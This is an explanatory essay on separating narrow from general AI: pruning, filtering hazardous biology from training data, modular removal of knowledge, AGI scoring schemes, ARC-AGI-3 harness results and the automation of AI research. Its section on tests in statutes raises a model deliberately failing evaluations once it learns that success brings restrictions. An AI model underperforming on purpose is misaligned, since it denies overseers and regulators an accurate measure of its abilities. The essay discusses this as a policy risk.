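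A skill can therefore be narrow in use and still require broad training. If office work resembles this puzzle, a company that wants only the final skill will have to teach the model many others first. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text, and AlphaZero learned chess from chess alone. But NVIDIA's mathematical specialists began as general models, possibly because proofs build on broader skills, or just because a general model was already available.

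### Cutting a general network down

Another approach, called pruning, is to train a broad model and then delete the parts that the target task doesn't use. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles and tried to keep one composite skill while removing the other. They switched off neurons one at a time, measured how much the wanted skill declined, and deleted the least important neurons first. The wanted skill deteriorated quickly. A little further training restored it, but they could often partly restore the unwanted skill too, because enough of it had survived. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random values from which training started.

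A second method worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the puzzle they wanted it to keep solving, with a penalty on the size of each neuron's connections. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's connections towards zero unless the neuron is needed for the task. The researchers could then delete more neurons, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

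They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a general digit recogniser gave 97 per cent accuracy with fewer neurons and less training data than distillation or training from scratch. They got a similar result when they pruned a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and then retrained it to predict Python code. The comparison assumes that someone has already trained the general model.

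In the Python experiment, models pruned at random performed about as well after retraining as models that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a distinct set of Python neurons. The researchers also didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so although the models were smaller and good at Python, we don't know whether they were narrow.

Another limitation of pruning is that somebody has to build the general model first. Selling only the pruned version may keep dangerous abilities from customers, but the developer still has the original.

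### Removing a subject from the training data

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. If the developer removes the documents about a subject beforehand, the model has little chance to learn it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of hazardous biology by filtering their training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In another version, the researchers used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage of pretraining, and restored them. Filtering added less than 1 per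 cent to the computation.

To measure what the models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. Always picking the longest answer to the original multiple-choice questions scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

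O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss in the filtered models' abilities in 53 subjects outside biology, in physical common sense or in reading comprehension. But they had not trained these models to compete with the best of their size, so the tests could not show whether filtering harms abilities that only stronger models have.

The removal also held up under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

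The filter gave much less protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with access to a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use a technical passage, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same search tool directly, in which case the model might not help much.

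A more precise filter can remove more of a model's knowledge of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about indoor farming could lose a phrase about salmonella and keep the rest. They tried to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. One filtered model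 wrote grammatically but got the medicine wrong, stating that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model, has been less durable. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, a leading unlearning method withstood only about a thirteenth as much relearning as token filtering. Even perfect removal might not last, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model can lose all its information about a subject and keep its capacity to relearn it. Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. According to *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), the damage is greater when the removed knowledge shares more structure with what remains.

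### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from the documents they miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that they could delete. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology. When the model read a biology article, only the reserved part could change. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting its parameters to zero.

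They then measured how much further training each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| How they removed biology | Further training steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Confining biology to a reserved part and deleting it | 350 |

Confinement did as well here as the strict filter, which had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Confinement slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 per cent.

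The method's main advantage is that it tolerates poor labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine what it learned of Spanish to a reserved part of the model. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

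In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised or private code. A company can switch on any combination of the four, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A virology laboratory could use a version with the virology module, while the public used one without it. With 800 million parameters, the modular model performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, which took five times as much computation in total.

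The experiment was also run with only half of the training data labelled. Without the relevant modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85 per cent. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which it also learns from the rest of its training data, so the 60 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that the removal was poor.

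Newer methods are designed to make removal more lasting or easier to apply. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, on top of filtering, more than doubled resistance to relearning at every model size tested. Shilov's and Roland's methods require training from scratch, whereas *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) aims to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model.

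### Whether practice in one field improves others

When a developer removes a subject from a model's training data, the model may still learn it from the rest. The same problem arises for general skills. If learning to program makes a model better at reasoning about everything, a company that wants only a coding assistant will get a better general reasoner as well.

Several studies suggest that training a model on code also improves its performance on other tasks. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained partly on code reasoned better, including on problems in ordinary language. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise cites gains on tasks unrelated to programming. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports that networks first trained on code-based exercises later learned stories and program code better than networks that had not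 done the exercises. Because the exercises had no obvious similarity to language, the paper attributes the benefit to shared structural skills, such as handling nested expressions and keeping track of changing information.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) finds that one-billion-parameter models trained on a larger share of code did worse on tests of physical common sense and somewhat better on tests of social reasoning. On several tests, a larger share of code helped at some model sizes and hurt at others.

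Results for mathematics are also mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers more than 20 models that were good at mathematical tests, only some of which had also improved in other fields. Gains spread more widely with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, than with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), extra training on code made the models better at programming but worse at mathematics, while training on logic puzzles had the opposite effect.

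These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies of early training examine how a model first acquires general skills, whereas the experiments with code and puzzles gave extra practice to models that already had many. A model can get slightly worse at mathematics while practising programming and still have a wide range of skills. The negative results are therefore only weak evidence that a company could build a model that programs very well but reasons badly about everything else.

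These results bear on a question that Michaud and colleagues leave open. A general model may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own task, in which case a developer could in principle copy out the useful ones. Or its abilities may come from a single underlying algorithm, and then a narrow model as strong as the general one could be very hard to make. Practice in one field should help nearly everywhere if there is a single algorithm, and nowhere else if the mechanisms are completely separate. The mixed results suggest something in between.

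### Facts and general skills

Most removal experiments on language models targeted a subject such as biology or medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. They don't expect filtering to work as well for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attempts at misuse.

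Researchers also removed Spanish and Lisp, which are skills more than collections of facts. As with virology, a classifier can easily recognise the texts that teach them. Planning and reasoning are not taught by a distinct set of texts. Recipes, proofs, court judgments and travel itineraries all give a model some practice, and a filter that removed them all would leave little worth training on. Rathi and Radford see a milder form of this problem even in medicine. Their classifier finds text about medicine, but the ideal filter would find any text that makes a model better at medicine, which could include passages on other subjects.

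Superintelligence would depend on both specialist knowledge and general skills, but more on the skills. A system that reasons well can look up facts it lacks, much as the filtered models used the abstracts in their prompts. A bad planner seems far less likely to become a good one by reading a page about planning. An everyday assistant needs the same general skills, since arranging a team dinner takes planning and some reasoning about what colleagues want. Removing its ability to plan would therefore make it much less useful to nearly all customers, while removing virology wouldn't affect most of them.

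A developer could still try filtering only AI research out of the training data. People who use the model to book restaurants wouldn't need it, and a model trained without it would be a poor starting point for recursive self-improvement. But a capable model could read the research papers later, and AI research also relies on programming, which many customers want.

### From small models to large ones

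The models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. But the evidence on scale is encouraging for removing subjects from a model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion, for filtering and for their modules, although they trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once. They suggest that a small model gains mostly from general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger one gains more from details of the subject, which it can't learn if text on that subject is missing. Both studies compare against an unfiltered model of the same size, so they don't show that a large filtered model knows less about the subject than a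 small one.

The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. It might also work out missing facts from related ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered evidence in their training data, and lists as an open question whether they could develop dangerous abilities from text that a filter had approved. Commercial models are also trained extensively after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would preserve or weaken the separation.

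Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does not remove general skills such as learning from a few examples and drawing inferences from incomplete evidence. The better a model becomes at these skills, the less a gap in its knowledge is likely to limit it.

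## Scoring general intelligence with tests

Since developers can't easily filter reasoning or planning out of a model, a lawmaker might instead try to measure those skills and restrict any system that scores too high. Morris and colleagues' grid doesn't include a list of tasks for measuring them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list in *A Definition of AGI* and used it to score AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI.

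### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. A full score requires mastery of every ability tested, which a college degree doesn't ensure, so the standard is higher than it sounds. But it is based on one person's abilities rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it excludes physical skills and economic value.

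The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten abilities for machines out of the rest, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

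| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning: solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory: holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage: learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval: recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
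| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. This weighting may be reasonable for a broad picture of human cognition, but a regulator worried about superintelligence would want planning to count for much more.

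The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders can reach different totals. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 4 points out of 10 for working memory. On one working-memory task in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.99 out of 1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48. A grader who relied heavily on that task would give GPT-5 a higher mark than Hendrycks and colleagues did.

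Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google DeepMind launched a public contest to build tests for the abilities described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected that the remaining gap would be closed mostly by ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, put the chance of some system scoring at least 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

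### What an average hides

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn about their own total, saying such a system would have a form of "amnesia" and would need to relearn the context in every interaction. They compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for the same reason, and also objects to testing a system only once.

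A geometric mean penalises a gap more heavily. For ten abilities, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. It is also extremely sensitive near zero. If the system with amnesia improved its memory score from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two. He starts from a family of averages,

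$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores for the ten abilities and $p$ sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. With just two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, the three results are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

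On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.) The new scores depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. He replaces each one with a millionth of full marks to keep it from reducing the result to 0. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. Using a billionth instead would have given about 8 per cent.

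Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. Two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support for the 24 per cent figure, because a test's designers decide how hard it is. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test, rejected any question that leading models could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). A low score on such a test shows little about how far a model is from human ability.

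The choice of abilities matters at least as much as the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement. A chatbot with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 per cent by that method and 100 per cent by the method of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Fourati's stricter scoring seems right for judging a claim that a system has reached AGI, because an adult who could never form new memories would not be functioning normally. It is worse for a safety rule, because a system that cannot form new memories might still be excellent at AI research, and a rule that used the geometric mean would score it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which does all AI research and development without people, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

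AI companies also work around the missing memory by letting a model reread very long records or giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt they would be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers several designs, including one that keeps the whole conversation, one that gives the model a notepad, and coding tools that automatically condense a long conversation.

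This makes it unclear what a grader should mark. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions asks the AI to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A model alone would fail, but an assistant that saves notes could pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

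Memory was still a weakness in 2026. On *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests how well AI agents learn from experience, Claude Opus 5 averaged 42 per cent in a first trial and 48 in a second, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28 and 33. These figures don't convert into points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

### Whether abilities rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why the model of human intelligence has a general factor. If AI abilities have one too, a developer may be unable to improve some of them without improving the rest, and it would be technically difficult to separate superintelligence from general intelligence.

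Researchers have looked for a general factor by treating each AI model as a test-taker. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 language models, a small sample for this method, and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found one factor that contributed heavily to every benchmark, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that size explained only 25 per cent of the variance between models.

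Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. The first sum captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled in the missing scores from models with similar results, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

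The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this common factor to put models on a single scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale has no maximum and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

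Benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, even when they test different subjects. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Abilities can share a strong common factor and still be separable. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because older children have both, but neither causes the other. AI developers increase computing power and training data together each year, and use them to improve many abilities at once. Suppose coding and translation were independent skills, and each new generation of models received more training in both. Scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on one test might go with 25, 45, 65 and 85 on the other. The correlation would be perfect,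 although a developer could have trained either skill alone. Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark results, a "deep" one and a "contingent" one, much like the single algorithm and the separate mechanisms that Michaud and colleagues consider. In the contingent world, developers work on every ability separately because customers want all of them. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and exceptional mathematics did not follow automatically.

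To find out whether abilities are really linked, researchers have to change one and measure the others. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering hazardous biology out of training data, with no apparent loss in other subjects. A factor analysis of ordinary models would probably have shown biology scores rising with the rest. Nobody has done a similar experiment on planning or reasoning, so the common factor might still reflect a real link between the general skills that matter most for superintelligence.

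GPT-5's uneven scores don't prove separability either. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so those two abilities don't have to improve at the same rate. But GPT-5 lacked memory because developers didn't know how to build it well, not because they had learned to leave it out. Customers would like an assistant that remembers their preferences, so companies have good reason to fill this gap. In other cases the unevenness is small. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the Chinese model similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026.

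### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly partly because the official harness discarded its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy, which was to retain that reasoning and condense the conversation when it got too long.

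OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much it reasons before each answer.

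| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, so the harness mattered more than the effort. The difference is largely one of memory, which was also GPT-5's weakest ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Giving a system a better way to store its reasoning can look like cheating or like a fair test of the product, depending on whether the tester wants to measure the model or the whole system.

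OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how this figure came to be reported alongside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparison greatly exaggerated the improvement, and TNW admits that its own first report repeated it. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

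ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the human players kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter makes the model's conditions more like theirs in this respect. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. However, the run was far more expensive than human play. ARC Prize spent about $17,000 on it and paid people roughly $13 per game attempted.

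These results set off an argument about whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By its measure of actions, Astra had passed the human standard in these games, but ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It reasoned that the games, unlike most of life, are narrow, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. It had also warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

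ARC Prize's caution seems right. Hendrycks and colleagues count the abstract reasoning in ARC's tests as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 already had 7 of those points, so a full score on that ability would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. Astra has other strengths that GPT-5 lacked, but a result on one set of games can't show whether it has all ten abilities.

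Individual failures are also poor evidence that a model lacks general intelligence. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave a children's Pokémon game as an example of a task the leading models couldn't finish. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten one.

### A test in a statute

A law that named a particular AI test could be out of date within a year, though test scores appeal to lawmakers because they are numbers, like levels of uranium enrichment. GPT-5.5, whose Pro version appeared in April 2026, scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and by September Astra could score almost 100. Once most leading models get nearly full marks, a test no longer distinguishes between them. Tests of human-level ability can also fail to identify superintelligence, since a superintelligence and a very capable adult would both get 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

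The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids a ceiling by adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions to the index in a single update. But a legal threshold based on the index would depend on a private organisation's choice of tests and reference points, which it may revise. The index is also imprecise for models near a threshold. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with margins of about 3 points either way. A threshold of 162 would have covered Claude Fable 5 and exempted GPT-5.5 Pro, although the gap between their scores is well within those margins.

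Companies advertise high scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that some train their models on questions very similar or identical to those in the tests. The researchers propose rephrasing the questions or using new ones of the same kind. Keeping the questions secret would help, but one of Schuett's requirements is that people can understand what a law covers. A regulator could publish the tasks and keep the questions secret, just as learner drivers know which skills the examiner will assess but not the exact route.

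If a high score brought restrictions, companies would have a motive to seek low ones. A developer could accurately report that Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort on the Standard harness, and leave out the 98 per cent it scored at the same effort with the adapter. The developer could also train a model to fail certain questions, or a model might fail them deliberately if it had learned that success leads to restrictions. A high score on new questions is good evidence that a system has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester didn't bring it out.

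A workable rule would therefore let official testers choose the settings and tools, and count the highest score they could get. Government institutes already test some models before release, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies have no obligation to heed the results, so the law would have to create one. It would also have to name an official grader, because Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different scores. Two companies can agree to let a panel decide whether a system is AGI, but a statute also binds developers who never agreed to that.

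With those provisions, a statute could use a test to decide which systems need closer inspection, and let an agency replace the test when models outgrow it. Defining superintelligence by the score would be much riskier. Companies sell the highest-scoring models for coding and office work, so a threshold low enough to catch a precursor would probably catch those products too. Raising the threshold would exempt more of them, but it could also exempt a system that was very good at building its successor but had poor vision and no lasting memory.

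## Coding assistants and the automation of AI research

Among everyday AI products, coding assistants have the abilities closest to those needed to build better AI. Customers want them to write, test and debug software with little supervision, in jobs that would take a programmer hours or days. Much of AI research consists of the same work, and better research produces better models. If this is right, a company that improves its coding assistant is also improving a precursor to superintelligence, whether or not it intends to.

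The feared route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some definitions of the term would cover almost any technology that has helped to improve itself, while others require AI to do all the research without people. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, or the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because improvements might get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

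### What customers buy and what researchers do

Coding assistants are clearly in demand. Anthropic found that users of its assistant, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, has more than doubled since late 2025.

These customers want longer jobs done, and the usual measure of progress is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four months.

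A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of tasks of that length, so a customer can't leave it alone for 12 hours and trust the result. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80 per cent reliability. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The current tasks therefore can't show how far a model exceeds that level.

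Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this scheme to classify what its researchers' coding agents produce. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

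Two of Anthropic's examples show how similar AI research can be to ordinary software maintenance. In the research example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. An engineer would have needed two or three days. In the maintenance example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in Anthropic's service to customers by a factor of a thousand. Both tasks took patient debugging in a large, unfamiliar codebase, a skill that a bank would also pay for. Training on code may improve a model's reasoning in other areas as well.

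The ability to decide what to research is harder to link to anything a bank would want from a coding assistant. Anthropic argues that this ability matters less than people think, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. That seems right as a description of recent years, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a tool for making those fixes.

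### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, and each figure has an obvious weakness. "Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its main codebase, and "R&D" means research and development.

| Company | Measure | Figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Counts lines, however trivial |
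| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, in Anthropic's words |
| Anthropic | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Median guess of 130 research staff |
| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | No standard method |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent effort per human workday, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Counts running time, whatever it achieves |

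The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and depends heavily on how the index defines "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February, so the rise to 26 per cent was fast. By August, over 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, but none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

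So Claude doesn't decide a quarter of Anthropic's research programme, and the index doesn't show that it produces a quarter of the progress. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes Anthropic's warning about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

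AI is already better than people at some well-defined research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

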